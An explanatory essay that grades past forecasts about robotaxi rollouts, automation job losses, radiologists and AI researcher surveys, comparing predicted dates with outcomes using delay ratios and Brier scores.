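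Brooks's dates for ten and fifty cities were good forecasts. They contradicted companies that were promising self-driving fleets for 2020 or 2021, and the ten-city milestone came only a year or so after his earliest date. They were also easy to prove wrong, because a rollout as fast as the one nuTonomy planned would have done so.

His 2032 date was a serious error about how the taxis would work. He thought they would need marked stops, like buses, for ten years after the first service began. He had allowed at least 14 years for taxis that stop anywhere, and they took about six and a half, so his delay ratio was at most 0.46. He was too pessimistic by about the same proportion as the median executive was too optimistic. In 2020 he wrote that none of his predictions had proved too pessimistic so far and that he feared he had been too optimistic.

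Brooks does not accept that his forecast missed, because Waymo's taxis still rely on remote help, which his 2019 definition ruled out. That is hard to defend as a reading of his forecast, because California's figures show that at least 96 in 100 rides need no remote help. Passengers are therefore getting the service that he said in 2018 Uber, Lyft and ordinary taxis already offered. His objection is stronger as a point about cost, since a company has to pay the remote staff.

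Brooks was right about Tesla. When Musk promised a million robotaxis for 2020, Brooks and the investor Kai-Fu Lee agreed to eat every one on the road at the end of that year, and there were none.

### Templeton's date for London

Brad Templeton, a software entrepreneur who had worked with Google's car project, told an audience in London in 2013 that robotaxis would reach the city on 22 June 2026. He recalls in *On Making an impossibly accurate prediction on robocars* (2026) that he chose the exact date as a joke but based it on his real forecasts at the time. He calls the prediction "impossibly spot on" because three companies were waiting for regulators' permission as the day approached.

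Strictly speaking, Templeton's forecast was wrong. At the end of October, Hong still listed London as a future market for Waymo, and Baidu was still running road tests there with Uber and Lyft, according to 杨. But Templeton made his forecast more than twelve and a half years ahead, so the delay ratio so far is only about 1.03. No executive in the table came as close with a forecast that far ahead. In the year Templeton made his, Nissan was promising consumers fully autonomous cars for 2020.

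This is only one forecast, though, and Templeton himself brought it back to public attention when it was about to look good. People who named other days for other cities have no reason to remind anyone of their forecasts. The exact day was luck, but the forecast is still useful because it shows that someone who knew the technology well in 2013 expected self-driving cars to take until the mid-2020s to reach a big European city.

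### Adoption studies and forecasting crowds

Researchers who studied how fast drivers replace their cars gave much later dates than the companies did. Todd Litman of the Victoria Transport Policy Institute in Canada expected driverless cars to make up 2–5% of new sales in the 2020s, at a high price. He did not expect them to make up about half of the cars on the road until the 2050s. The Insurance Information Institute, an American trade body, said in 2013 that truly autonomous vehicles would take 15 to 20 years to populate US roads, or until 2028 to 2033. The periods covered by these forecasts have not ended yet, but even Litman's sales forecast looks early, since no major maker yet sells such a car to private buyers.

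Consultancies were less cautious. McKinsey estimated in 2016 that up to 15% of new cars sold in 2030 could be fully autonomous. With about 80 million cars sold worldwide each year, 15% would be some 12 million cars. Waymo and Tesla now have around 5,000 taxis combined. Because McKinsey said "up to", almost any lower share would fit its forecast, which made it of little use to planners. By August 2024, Goldman Sachs expected Level 4 cars to reach about 2.5% of sales in 2030.

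Some analysts then overcorrected. In March 2023 GlobalData suggested that meaningful deployments of fully self-driving vehicles might not begin until nearer 2035. Waymo provided 15 million rides in 2025, a decade earlier, and that looks meaningful by most standards. In September 2023 S&P Global Mobility more carefully predicted that cars able to do everything a human driver can would probably not reach the public until after 2035. It is too early to judge that forecast, which is about something like Level 5 automation.

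The forecasting platforms were too optimistic in one case and too pessimistic in another. The Metaculus crowd thought a self-driving ride service was likely by the end of 2018, but Waymo's came about 21 months later. Good Judgment's crowd doubted that Waymo would launch, but the site's judges then counted a Waymo launch as having happened. Metaculus users were right to dismiss the idea of a driverless taxi ride from Oakland to San Francisco at the start of 2024. California didn't approve Waymo's expansion across the Bay Area until August 2026, and Hubbard notes that the company is opening the new territory gradually.

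Together with the Metaculus question on fully autonomous cars by 2018, that makes four resolved questions, on which the crowds' average Brier score was 0.32. That is worse than always saying 50%, though far better than Musk's confident promises would have scored. Four questions are too few to rank the crowds against anyone, but they do show that the crowds of 2016 shared some of the industry's optimism and that the crowd of 2022 no longer did.

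### Does a kinder definition rescue the executives?

A defender of the executives could say that they were right on the main point, because driverless taxis exist and people pay to ride in them. The defender could add that the sceptics keep their good record by refusing to count services that plainly work.

One way to test the argument is to rescore the table by the loosest reasonable standard, which counts a paid ride from any company in any city as "driverless cars". Waymo's Phoenix service of October 2020 then settles most of the claims. Nissan's ratio falls to 0.97 and Ford's to 0.77, so both dates held. Daimler's falls to about 0.6, so its chairman was too cautious. Musk's forecast of October 2014 scores almost exactly 1.0, with Waymo's service counted in place of Tesla's. Google's ratio stays at 1.3, and Musk's two-year forecast of December 2015 is still far too early at 2.4.

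The same lenient reading makes Brooks's forecasts less accurate. If the Phoenix suburbs count as a major city, the first driverless taxi service arrived more than a year before the earliest date he gave, and taxis that stop anywhere arrived eleven years before the earliest date he gave for them. So the complaint about definitions is largely fair for predictions of when the first service would exist. Carmakers who said 2020 or 2021 were closer to that date than Brooks was.

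Even loose scoring does not make the numerical forecasts correct. Under any definition of "driverless", Tesla did not have a million driverless taxis in 2020, and Lyft's service was not mostly driverless in 2021. Waymo reached ten cities roughly five years after nuTonomy's deadline for reaching that many. Loose scoring also credits Ford and Nissan with a service that Waymo, a competitor, built.

Almost everyone correctly predicted that driverless cars were coming, so that prediction alone deserves little credit. Brooks expected driverless taxis in ten big cities, and Litman expected driverless cars to become common. The forecasts differed on dates and numbers.

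### Whose dates a city planner should have used

City planners in 2017 had to make decisions about car parks, bus routes and road widening that would last for decades, and the executives' dates were the worst guide. Lyft's co-founder John Zimmer had predicted that private car ownership would all but end in major US cities by 2025, and a planner who believed him might have stopped providing for cars that residents still own. Doubling the executives' timelines, in line with the median ratio, would not have been enough, because it would put a mostly driverless Lyft in April 2027, little more than four months from now.

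The adoption researchers' dates were the right ones to use. By 2017, Litman was telling planners to expect few driverless cars in the 2020s and large effects on traffic and parking only from about the 2040s. Traffic in 2026 fits this well, even in California. Brooks's city counts, published on January 1, 2018, supported the same decisions and were more precise about driverless taxis.

A few cities needed rules for kerbs, airports and emergency vehicles before Brooks's date of 2032. A planner in Phoenix or San Francisco who waited until then would have had driverless taxis stopping all over town with no rules ready. The best evidence for those cities in 2017 was Waymo's trial in the Phoenix area, which was already open to the public. Most of the hundred largest American cities still have no Waymo service, so their planners lost nothing by ignoring the announcements.

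## What became of the forecasts that machines would take jobs?

American employers have far more people on their payrolls than in 2013, when two Oxford researchers estimated that 47% of US jobs were at high risk of automation. They were estimating what machines might be technically able to do, which is much harder to check than a forecast of job losses, but many people read the figure as a forecast that nearly half of all jobs would vanish. Forecasts of large job losses by a fixed date have done badly so far. The best-known recent warning, about entry-level office jobs, covers the years to 2030, and hiring of young people in such work has already weakened.

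### How Frey and Osborne reached 47%

Carl Benedikt Frey, an economist, and Michael Osborne, a machine-learning researcher, wanted to know which occupations computers could take over now that software could learn from large amounts of data. Frey and Osborne (2013), in *The Future of Employment*, worked from O*NET, a US Labor Department database that describes the tasks and skills of each occupation. It gave them 702 occupations, covering 138 million jobs. They then took four steps:

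1. **Labelling.** With a group of machine-learning researchers at an Oxford workshop, they marked 70 occupations as automatable (1) or not (0). An occupation got a 1 only if state-of-the-art equipment could do all of its tasks, given enough data. They chose the occupations they felt surest about.
2. **Bottlenecks.** They picked nine O*NET variables for things machines found hard. Three concerned physical work (finger dexterity, manual dexterity, cramped spaces), two creativity (originality, fine arts) and four social skill (perceptiveness, negotiation, persuasion, caring for others).
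3. **Classifier.** They fitted a statistical model, called a Gaussian process classifier, to the 70 labels. It gives each occupation a hidden "automatability" value f, on the assumption that occupations with similar bottleneck scores have similar values. The probability of automation is then 1/(1 + e⁻ᶠ), so f = 0 means 50% and f = 2 means 88%. The model supplied probabilities for all 702 occupations.
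4. **Threshold.** They called a probability of 0.7 or more high risk and anything under 0.3 low risk, then added up the jobs in each group as of 2010. The high-risk group had 47% of employment, the medium group 19% and the low group 33%.

Everyone in an occupation falls on the same side of the threshold. All tyre repairers, at 0.70, were counted as high risk, while no maids or housekeeping cleaners, at 0.69, were.

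Frey and Osborne tested the classifier 100 times by training it on half of the labels and having it predict the other half. Given one occupation labelled automatable and one labelled not, it ranked the automatable one higher about 89% of the time. The labels therefore fitted the nine variables, but the test could not show whether they were right, because nobody had yet automated most of the occupations.

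The labels are the weakest part of the method. Coelli and Borland (2019), in *Behind the headline number*, point out that the workshop marked 37 of the 70 occupations as fully automatable. These included accountants and auditors, whose listed tasks include interviewing staff and advising on record systems. The instruction to assume that enough data existed also left out the work of gathering information, which is a real part of many jobs. Of 13 skilled, non-routine occupations that the workshop marked automatable, 12 involved at least an average amount of this work.

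### What "a decade or two" referred to

Frey and Osborne wrote that high-risk jobs were potentially automatable "over some unspecified number of years, perhaps a decade or two". They left out wages, the price of machines, regulation and public resistance, all of which affect whether an employer buys a machine. They also ignored new jobs and the new tasks that workers take on when a machine does the old ones. In their section on limitations, they wrote that they "make no attempt to estimate how many jobs will actually be automated".

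Elsewhere they were less careful, writing that occupations with a high probability of automation were "likely to be substituted by computer capital relatively soon". They also put most workers in transport, logistics, office support and production in the first wave of automation. Readers therefore had some reason to mistake the paper for a forecast of job losses.

Frey and Osborne overestimated some of what machines would soon be able to do and underestimated other abilities. They called forklifts and farm vehicles "imminently automatable", partly because of progress on self-driving cars, yet the number of Americans driving industrial trucks and tractors rose by 28% between 2019 and 2024. They also thought highly creative occupations were unlikely to be automated in the coming decades, and gave writers a 4% chance of automation and editors 6%. By 2024, writing and editing were among the activities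 in which Microsoft's Copilot assistant was most useful. Writers still have jobs, so the forecast for their occupation has held up, but creativity proved a much weaker barrier to automation than they expected.

### Why task data brought the figure down to 9%

*The Risk of Automation for Jobs in OECD Countries* (Arntz, Gregory and Zierahn, 2016) used a survey that had asked individual workers in 21 countries which tasks they did, because two people with the same job title can do very different work. A bookkeeper who works alone on ledgers is easier to replace with a machine than one who spends the afternoon with clients.

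*The Risk of Automation for Jobs in OECD Countries* (2016) matched American respondents in a survey of adult skills to Frey and Osborne's automation probabilities and estimated how these varied with a person's tasks, education and other characteristics. The survey gave only broad occupational groups, so each person matched several probabilities, and the researchers repeatedly reweighted these towards the ones that best fitted the person's answers. They then predicted a probability for each worker and, like Frey and Osborne, counted those above 70% as being at high risk. Only 9% of American workers were in that group. The average for the 21 OECD countries studied was also 9%, ranging from 6% in Korea to 12% in Austria.

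The difference comes from jobs that look routine from their titles. Frey and Osborne gave bookkeeping, accounting and auditing clerks a 98% chance of automation, but in a separate survey only 24% of these clerks did their jobs without group work or face-to-face contact. The figures for retail salespeople were 92% and 4%.

But Arntz and colleagues built the lower number from Frey and Osborne's scores, so it relies on the same Oxford labels and is not independent evidence. Part of the drop may also come from the method. A statistical model's predictions usually vary less than the data behind them, so fewer workers will land above a high cut-off even if tasks matter little. And talking to customers does not necessarily protect a salesperson's job, because a shop can move its sales online, where nobody needs to talk.

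The 9% figure, like the 47%, measures technical potential, so a count of lost jobs cannot prove either right. But Arntz and colleagues also forecast that automation was unlikely to destroy large numbers of jobs, and ten years later that forecast looks good. They expected firms to adopt machines slowly, workers to switch tasks and new technology to create demand for labour elsewhere.

### Did the risky jobs shrink?

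Even if the scores were never meant to predict total employment, occupations scored as risky should have done worse than those scored as safe. The OECD's *What happened to jobs at high risk of automation?* (2021) tested this with the organisation's own scores, which put 14% of jobs at high risk. Coelli and Borland instead used Frey and Osborne's scores for the United States, as did the think tank ITIF in *Oops the Predicted 47 Percent of Job Loss from AI Didn't Happen* (2022) and Broady, Dunson and Barr in *Rethinking Automation Risk* (2026), which the Federal Reserve Bank of Chicago published.

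| Study | Occupations and period | Result |
|---|---|---|
| OECD | 38 groups in 21 countries, 2012–19 | Employment up 6% in the riskier half, 18% in the safer half |
| Coelli and Borland | US occupations, 2013–18 | Scores added nothing to older measures of how routine a job is |
| ITIF | US occupations, 2013–21 | Correlation of 0.26 between risk and job loss |
| Broady and colleagues | 70 US occupations, 2019–24 | High risk down 3%, moderate down 6%, low up 8% |

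The risk scores only weakly predicted which occupations would do badly. The correlation of 0.26 means that risk accounts for about 7% of the variation in job changes. Insurance underwriters were near the top of Frey and Osborne's list, but their number grew by 16.4%, while the number of recreational therapists, who were at the safe end, fell by 8.9%. In the OECD's data, food preparation assistants had the highest risk of any group but the second-fastest growth.

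Broady and colleagues' averages need care because they give every occupation equal weight and cover only occupations with unusually high or low scope for AI assistance. Employment fell by 51% among telemarketers and 47% among switchboard operators, much as Frey and Osborne would have expected. But the high-risk group also includes models, a small occupation whose employment rose by 131%. Without models, the group's average decline would be about 6%, the same as for the moderate-risk group. On these figures, the scores distinguished safe jobs from the rest but not moderate-risk jobs from high-risk ones. The pandemic came in the middle of the period and affected many of the same jobs.

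Coelli and Borland's result is the most damaging for the Oxford method. Frey and Osborne's probabilities did not help to explain which occupations grew or shrank once Coelli and Borland accounted for a simple classification that economists already had. It sorts work as routine or non-routine, and as manual or mental.

The official forecasters did better on total employment. In *Reassessing the impact of artificial intelligence on employment*, Handel (2026) checked predictions of mass job loss and the US Bureau of Labor Statistics' projections of modest change against employment from 2010 to 2023. The bureau's projections fit the data much better, and Handel found little sign that technology had caused a break with earlier trends. The bureau assumed that technology would keep changing work at its usual pace, a form of trend extrapolation. This was the right baseline for 2010–23, but forecasts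 made this way would be slow to reflect a real break.

### A consultancy's forecast for 2021

Forrester, a research and consulting firm, was more definite than the academics. In September 2016 it forecast that robots and software agents would eliminate 6% of US jobs (nearly nine million) by 2021, starting with customer service representatives and later reaching truck and taxi drivers.

US payrolls instead grew from about 145 million in the month of the forecast to about 149 million in December 2021, despite the pandemic, and unemployment fell from 5.0% to 3.9%. Forrester could argue that automation removed many jobs while employers created others, since nobody keeps a full count of jobs lost to machines. But Broady and colleagues found that customer service representatives, whose jobs were supposed to go first, fell in number by only 7% between 2019 and 2024. If the forecast meant a net loss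 of 6% of jobs, its delay ratio is already at least 1.9.

### Geoffrey Hinton and the radiologists

Geoffrey Hinton, who later shared a Nobel prize for his work on neural networks, made the most quoted forecast about a single profession. At a conference in Toronto in autumn 2016, he compared radiologists to the cartoon coyote that has run off a cliff but not yet looked down. "People should stop training radiologists now," he said, adding that there were plenty already. He thought it obvious that deep learning would do better than radiologists within five years, though he allowed that it might take ten, and both deadlines have now passed.

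Hinton's advice on training was badly wrong, because demand for radiologists rose over the following decade. Deena Mousa reported in the magazine *Works in Progress* in 2025 that American training programmes in diagnostic radiology had offered a record 1,208 places that year, and that vacancy rates were at an all-time high. Radiologists earned $520,000 on average, 48% more than in 2015, or roughly 9% more after inflation. The *New York Times* reported in May 2025 that the Mayo Clinic, a large American hospital group, had increased its radiology staff by 55% since 2016, to more than 400.

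The statement looks much better as a forecast about software reading images. In January 2020 Google researchers reported in *Nature* that their system had outperformed all six radiologists in a test on mammograms. In 2022 regulators in Europe approved a program that reports on healthy chest X-rays without a radiologist. A Swedish trial with more than 100,000 women published its detection results in 2025. Radiologists who used AI to sort and mark mammograms found 29% more cancers than those working without it, and did 44% less reading. By the time of Mousa's article, US regulators had cleared more than 700 AI products for radiology.

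Better image-reading software did not eliminate radiologists' jobs, partly because they do much else. Mousa cites a 2012 study in which staff radiologists at three hospitals spent only 36% of their time interpreting images. The rest included talking to other doctors, supervising scans and teaching. Arntz and colleagues made the same point about the range of tasks in bookkeepers' work, and it proved correct in radiology. Most of the software products also look for only one kind of finding in one kind of scan.

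Hinton began to qualify the claim as early as 2017, when he told *The New Yorker* that radiologists would move from perceptual work to more cognitive work. That was a forecast that the job would change, not disappear. In 2025 he told the *Times* that he had spoken too broadly, had meant only image analysis, and had been wrong about the timing but not the direction. He now expected AI and radiologists to read most images together. That is a fair account of the technology, but it doesn't justify his advice to stop training radiologists, which depended on the timing.

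### Exposure to language models

After ChatGPT appeared in November 2022, researchers repeated the Oxford exercise for language models, this time scoring tasks. Eloundou and colleagues (2023), some of them at OpenAI, published the best-known version, *GPTs are GPTs*. They called a task "exposed" if a language model, alone or with added software, could at least halve the time it takes without loss of quality. Human raters and GPT-4 both scored the tasks. About 80% of American workers had at least a tenth of their tasks exposed, and about 19% had at least half.

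We can infer even less about job losses from these figures than from the 47%. A lawyer who drafts contracts in half the time may take on more clients, or the firm may hire fewer lawyers, and the exposure score is the same in both cases. The study also gave no date by which anyone would use the software. Its claim was about what the software could do, and that claim has held up well.

Later researchers used records of AI use instead of judgement. Tomlinson and colleagues used 200,000 Copilot conversations from 2024 to score how suited occupations were to AI, and Broady and colleagues compared those scores with employment. Between 2019 and 2024, employment grew 4% in the most suited occupations and fell about 1% in the least suited. Most of that period came before employers had used language models for long, so the comparison is a weak test of how the models will affect jobs.

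### Amodei's warning and the labour market of 2026

In May 2025 Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, told Axios that AI could eliminate half of all entry-level white-collar jobs and that unemployment could reach 10–20% within one to five years. ITIF's *New Evidence Contradicts Myth that AI Is Destroying Jobs* (2026) treats this as one of several "dire predictions" that the data refute, but it appeared only 13 months into a forecast period that runs to May 2030.

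The early end of the window has passed without anything like those numbers. US unemployment was 4.0% in November 2026, according to HRD America's *November jobs report shows surprise loss of 6,000 U.S. jobs*, slightly below the 4.2% rate in the month Amodei spoke. SIEPR, an economic policy institute at Stanford, found that unemployment since 2022 had risen by 0.77 percentage points among the workers most exposed to AI and 0.85 points among the least exposed. If AI were already putting large numbers of people out of work, the most exposed workers should have done worse.

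But unemployment rates can miss a change in who gets hired. In *Canaries in the Coal Mine*, Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen (2026) used monthly payroll records for between 3.5 and 5 million American workers at firms that stayed in the data from January 2021 to June 2026. They sorted occupations into five groups by exposure, using Eloundou and colleagues' ratings. From November 2022 to June 2026, employment rose by about 6% in the whole sample and by about 4% in the most exposed group.

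Among workers aged 22 to 25, employment fell by about 11% in the two groups of jobs most exposed to AI and grew by about 10% in the other three. Employment in the exposed jobs was therefore 19% lower than if it had kept pace with the rest (0.89 / 1.10 = 0.81). The gap was 15% in July 2025. It arose mainly because firms hired fewer young people, not because of dismissals, and it was concentrated in occupations where people use AI to replace tasks instead of to help with them. Older workers showed no comparable gap.

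Brynjolfsson and colleagues do not claim that AI caused all of this. The gap shrinks when they account for the education each occupation requires, some of the divergence began before ChatGPT, and national surveys show a weaker pattern. But the gap kept widening long after US interest rates had peaked, so higher borrowing costs are a poor explanation.

Evidence from other countries is mixed. The Banque de France found in *Generative AI: the first changes in the labour market are affecting young people* (2026) that permanent hiring of young people had fallen further since late 2022 in occupations more exposed to AI, with no discernible drop in total headcount. This fits Brynjolfsson and colleagues' account. According to Head Topics' *StatCan study finds little evidence AI is driving youth hiring decline* (2026), Statistics Canada found no broad evidence that AI had substantially reduced hiring,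 and youth hiring also fell in jobs with little exposure, which suggests a weak job market for young workers generally. Brookings' *Research on AI and the labor market is still in the first inning* calls claims of harm to particular groups premature.

Extrapolating the trend gives a rough check on Amodei's number. The American gap for young workers widened by four points in the eleven months to June 2026. At that pace it would reach about 36% by May 2030, which would badly hurt people starting careers but still fall short of the half he forecast. The gap is also a relative measure, and part of it reflects growth in other jobs. The effect would therefore have to speed up for his forecast to come true. That is possible given how fast the models are improving, but the payroll data to June 2026 don't yet show an effect on the scale he described.

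### Which forecasts are still open

Amodei's unemployment figure will be the easiest to check. If the US rate stays below 10% until the end of May 2030, the outcome he warned of will not have happened in time. A severe recession could also push the rate above 10%, so confirming the forecast would require evidence of what caused the rise. The claim about entry-level jobs is harder to check because Amodei did not define them or give a starting count. He also said "could" without giving a probability, so no Brier score could be calculated even if the outcome clearly failed to happen.

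Senator Bernie Sanders has made a bolder claim, that AI and automation could eliminate nearly 100 million American jobs over a decade, including those of 47% of truck drivers, 64% of accountants and 40% of registered nurses. The figures for each occupation make his claim more useful than most warnings, because by the mid-2030s researchers could check official employment counts to see whether the losses came in the occupations he expected.

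Frey and Osborne forecast which jobs could technically be automated, and employment counts cannot test that. Their paper will be twenty years old in 2033, but they called the number of years their forecast covered "unspecified". Exposure scores have no deadline. Most of the dates that AI researchers have given for the full automation of labour are still decades away.

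## How accurate have surveys of AI researchers been?

In 2016, AI researchers predicted the overall pace of their field about right, but most of the dates they have given since have been too late. Respondents to the first Expert Survey on Progress in AI (ESPAI) expected AI to master roughly nine of 32 tasks by early 2023, and it mastered about ten. They were much worse at predicting which tasks those would be. They expected research-level mathematics in the 2060s and laundry folding in 2021 or 2022, but AI achieved the mathematics first.

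### Who answers the survey

Katja Grace has led the survey four times, according to the methods *FAQ* of her research project, AI Impacts. She wrote to people who had published at NeurIPS or ICML, two leading machine-learning conferences, and received 352 replies in 2016 and 738 in 2022. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Stewart and colleagues, 2024) describes the 2023 round, which widened the pool to six publication venues and drew 2,778 respondents. The latest round, in December 2024, had 1,580 respondents (AI Impacts, *Advanced AI according to 1,580 researchers*).

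Most of the researchers invited don't respond, and the response rate fell from 21% in 2016 to 17% in 2022 and 15% in 2023. One reader, commenting on Grace's (2024) summary, *Survey of 2,778 AI authors*, argued that researchers who don't worry about AI's risks may never have opened the survey. The survey team later found that most groups of researchers had replied at similar rates, but comparing response rates can't show whether those who replied held different opinions from others in their group. Sarma and colleagues suggest that surveys like this may attract people who are optimistic about the field. If so, a full sample would have given later dates, and the forecasts that proved too late would have been even further off.

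### How thousands of answers become one date

The survey asks about timing in two formats, and each respondent sees only one. In the fixed-probability format, respondents give the number of years until a milestone has a 10%, 50% and 90% chance of being feasible. In the fixed-year format, they give the chance that it will be feasible within a set number of years, usually 10, 20 and 50.

Both formats produce three points per person, each pairing a year with a probability. Grace and colleagues fit a gamma distribution to these points. This is a curve with two adjustable parameters, and here it gives the probability that the milestone will have arrived by any given year. If Fᵢ(t) is respondent i's probability that it arrives within t years, the survey's combined forecast for n respondents is the average

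F(t) = (1/n) × Σ Fᵢ(t)

and the headline date is the year in which F reaches 50%.

Suppose three researchers give a milestone a 95%, a 45% and a 25% chance of arriving by 2040, and the headline date is the year their average reaches 50%. The average for 2040 is 55%, so the headline date falls before 2040, even though two of the three think the milestone is more likely to come later. Using the middle researcher's 50% date instead would give a year after 2040. Adamczewski (2024), in *How should we analyse survey forecasts of AI timelines?*, notes that fitting a curve to each researcher's answers and combining the curves both involve judgement, so the same replies can produce different published dates for the same task.

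### The first 32 tasks

Levermore graded the 2016 forecasts in February 2023, using the median answers from the fixed-probability format. The researchers' Brier score was 0.21, and he concluded that they had done "a fairly good job". He also calculated that their score would have worsened to 0.27 if they had expected everything to take one and a half times as long, and to 0.29 if they had expected everything sooner by the same factor. So they had the general speed of progress about right.

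The score looks less impressive next to a simple baseline. Nine tasks out of 32 is 28%. A forecaster who gave every task a 28% chance, without reading what any of them was, would have scored

(10 × 0.72² + 22 × 0.28²) / 32 ≈ 0.22

The researchers' separate forecasts for the 32 tasks were barely better than that. Levermore's method makes them look slightly worse than they were, because he rounds most probabilities down to 10%, 50% or 90%. With the finer probabilities behind his estimate of nine tasks, the score is about 0.20, which is still only a small gain from knowing what the tasks were.

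Levermore saw some evidence that the researchers could tell which areas would move fastest. When he reassigned their forecasts to the tasks at random, the score rose to 0.31. But he did this only once, and the average over every possible reassignment would be lower, at about 0.27. Roughly one reassignment in nine would score at least as well as the real forecasts. AI had managed half of the eight tasks that the researchers had given at least a 50% chance, compared with a quarter of the other 24. This suggests some skill at ordering the tasks, but luck could explain the result.

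Many of the answers also look like round numbers. For 15 of the 32 tasks, the median respondent gave AI an even chance of success within exactly ten years. Those tasks included beating people in a 5-kilometre race, assembling any Lego set, transcribing speech and writing a song that could pass for Taylor Swift's. AI progressed faster than the researchers expected in writing and coding, and more slowly in games and robotics. The total was so close because these errors roughly cancelled out.

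### The same forecasts in late 2026

The writer Scott Alexander graded the list separately in *Through a Glass Darkly*. He counts the same ten successes as Levermore plus one more, high-school history essays, which he dates to 2023. The table uses his dates for tasks that AI had done by then. The truck-driving date comes from Grace and her co-authors' paper on the 2016 round, *When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?*, which combined both question formats.

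| Task | Even chance by (2016 survey) | Achieved | Delay ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Play well enough to win the World Series of Poker | 2019 | 2019 | 1.0 |
| Beat the best humans at the video game Angry Birds | 2020 | Not by early 2023 | At least 1.6 |
| Group objects of unfamiliar kinds | 2020–21 | 2021 | 1.1 |
| Fold laundry as well as a person | 2021–22 | Not by early 2023 | At least 1.2 |
| Write a good high-school history essay | 2023 | 2023 | 1.0 |
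| Write simple algorithms in Python | 2026 | 2021 | 0.5 |
| Give good answers to questions with no settled answer | 2026 | 2022 | 0.6 |
| Do a truck driver's job | 2027 | Still open | At least 0.9 |
| Match the top entrants in the Putnam competition | 2051 | 2026 at the latest | At most 0.3 |
| Prove theorems fit for top mathematics journals | 2066 | 2026 | 0.2 |

If a group is well calibrated, about half of the tasks it forecasts should arrive before their 50% dates and half after. The first seven rows roughly fit this pattern. Alexander reviewed the whole list in 2023, found six dates too early and six too late, and called the accuracy "mind-boggling".

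The mathematics rows changed the assessment of the surveys' accuracy. On 6 October 2026, OpenAI released solutions to a large set of open problems. Proofs and Prompts' *100+ reactions to 100+ solutions* (2026) collected mathematicians' responses over the next few days. Tim Santens wrote that he had considered one of the results, known as Quasi-Riemann, "complete science fiction". Roman Sauer recognised one of his favourite techniques in the solutions to two problems that he said could not be further apart.

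Levermore's label for the theorem task includes generating theorems as well as proving them. OpenAI's models worked on problems that mathematicians had already posed, so a strict grader could decide that they only partly completed the task. The models clearly did the proving part, and Alexander's wording of the task includes only that part.

The Putnam is an annual one-day contest for North American undergraduates, and its problems have known solutions. Models that can settle open research problems should be able to match its best entrants. The table therefore uses 2026 as the latest possible date.

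The 2016 respondents' median answers gave AI a 10% chance of doing the theorem task by 2026 and a 10% chance of doing the Putnam only by 2031. AI has now done both, which adds at least 0.81 per task to the squared error. Only four of the 32 tasks had even-chance dates later than 2026, and AI has done at least these two. Because the two tasks are closely related, this is closer to one big miss than two independent ones. But AI had still not done the Angry Birds or laundry tasks by early 2023, though respondents had expected it to do them decades before the mathematics.

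The forecast for truck driving runs to the end of 2027. The survey's definition requires a machine that does the whole job better and more cheaply than a human driver, while the driverless taxis of 2026 work within set areas and get help from remote staff. If no machine that meets the definition is feasible by then, the forecast will have been too early, like the one for laundry.

### Future dates for things AI had already done

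Grace repeated the survey in the summer of 2022 with the same wording and the same definition of an expert. About 6% of the respondents had also taken part in 2016. The new group did much worse. Alexander counts nine tasks that AI achieved before the respondents' median forecast, and none that came on time or late. Eight of the nine fell outside their 90% range.

AI had arguably already done some of these tasks when the respondents answered. In 2019 a program called Pluribus beat professional poker players, including a World Series of Poker champion, at Texas hold 'em. All three judges who graded the tasks agreed that this was enough to count the poker task as done, but the 2022 respondents gave AI an even chance of doing it by 2027. They also gave 2025 for grouping unfamiliar objects and for writing simple Python, both of which Alexander dates to 2021.

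Respondents have a partial defence. Asking how many years something will take implies that it hasn't happened yet, so someone who had read about Pluribus might have decided that the question referred to something harder. A reasonable specialist could perhaps also deny that beating a few professionals is the same as winning a huge tournament.

ChatGPT provides a better test because it came out about three months after the survey closed. The judges ruled that it met five more milestones, which respondents had expected to take between four and ten years. Nobody could have thought the questions about those five were trick questions.

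Many earlier predictors of human-level AI seem to have named a comfortable waiting time whatever the year, and Alexander suspects the survey's respondents did the same. If respondents had a stable view of the technology, their dates would change only when they learned something new, whereas always naming the same waiting time would move the dates back six years between the 2016 and 2022 surveys. The median slip across the 32 tasks was three years. The 2022 answers cluster even more than the 2016 ones, with half of the tasks given an even chance by 2027, exactly five years ahead.

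On this account, the 2016 respondents were partly lucky. They tended to answer five or ten years, which happened to fit a period that ended with large language models. The same habit led to poor forecasts in 2022, when many of the same tasks were only months away. The 2022 respondents expected AI to master Angry Birds first, and the order in which they expected AI to master the tasks had a correlation of only 0.1 to 0.2 with the actual order.

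But the stock-answer theory doesn't explain everything. Between the two surveys, the forecast date for winning the Putnam moved from 2051 to 2027, and the date for publishable theorems moved from 2066 to 2037. Both changes were in the right direction, and the Putnam date was close. Respondents could revise a forecast sharply, at least where they had noticed progress.

Some of the bad answers may have a simpler explanation. The survey assigns its tasks to people at random, and publishing at a machine-learning conference makes someone an expert on only a small part of AI. A researcher who works on robot arms may be asked about computer poker without ever having followed it.

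### How much the wording matters

The two question formats should produce matching answers, but the 2016 respondents' answers didn't match consistently. A researcher who expects an even chance within ten years should say 50% when asked about the next ten years. In the fixed-probability format, respondents gave ten years for an even chance that AI could write a top-forty song, but the median chance that others gave for the same ten years was 27.5%. Across ten tasks, Levermore found that the fixed-year format gave later forecasts for five, the same for three and earlier ones for two.

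The question format has a large effect on forecasts of high-level machine intelligence (HLMI), the point at which unaided machines can do every task better and more cheaply than human workers. In 2023 the fixed-probability answers implied a 50% chance of HLMI within 17 years, while the fixed-year answers implied the same chance within 34. Grace and colleagues don't know which format is more accurate, so they give the two equal weight.

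This matters for the favorable assessments of the 2016 survey, because Levermore and Alexander both used only the fixed-probability answers. Alexander praises the respondents for saying that AI would write good history essays in 2023. The original paper, which combined the formats, gave 2026, which was three years too late.

A second wording effect is even larger. Besides HLMI, the survey asks about the full automation of labour, when machines could do every occupation better and more cheaply than people. The dates for the two should be close together, because both questions ask about feasibility, not adoption, and machines that can do every task ought to be able to do every job.

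| Survey | Even chance of HLMI | Even chance of full automation of labour |
|---|---|---|
| 2016 | 2061 | 2138 |
| 2022 | 2060 | 2164 |
| 2023 | 2047 | 2116 |

Grace and colleagues can't say what causes the gap. The automation question comes after several questions about particular jobs, such as surgeon and truck driver, and considering these may make people more cautious. Only the HLMI question includes an instruction to assume that science continues without major disruption. Some people may also picture robots when they read "occupation" and software when they read "task", or may answer about adoption despite the instructions. None of these seems a good reason for a difference of 69 years. Depending on the question, a journalist could cite the 2023 survey for the claim that machines will outdo people at everything in 24 years or in 93 years.

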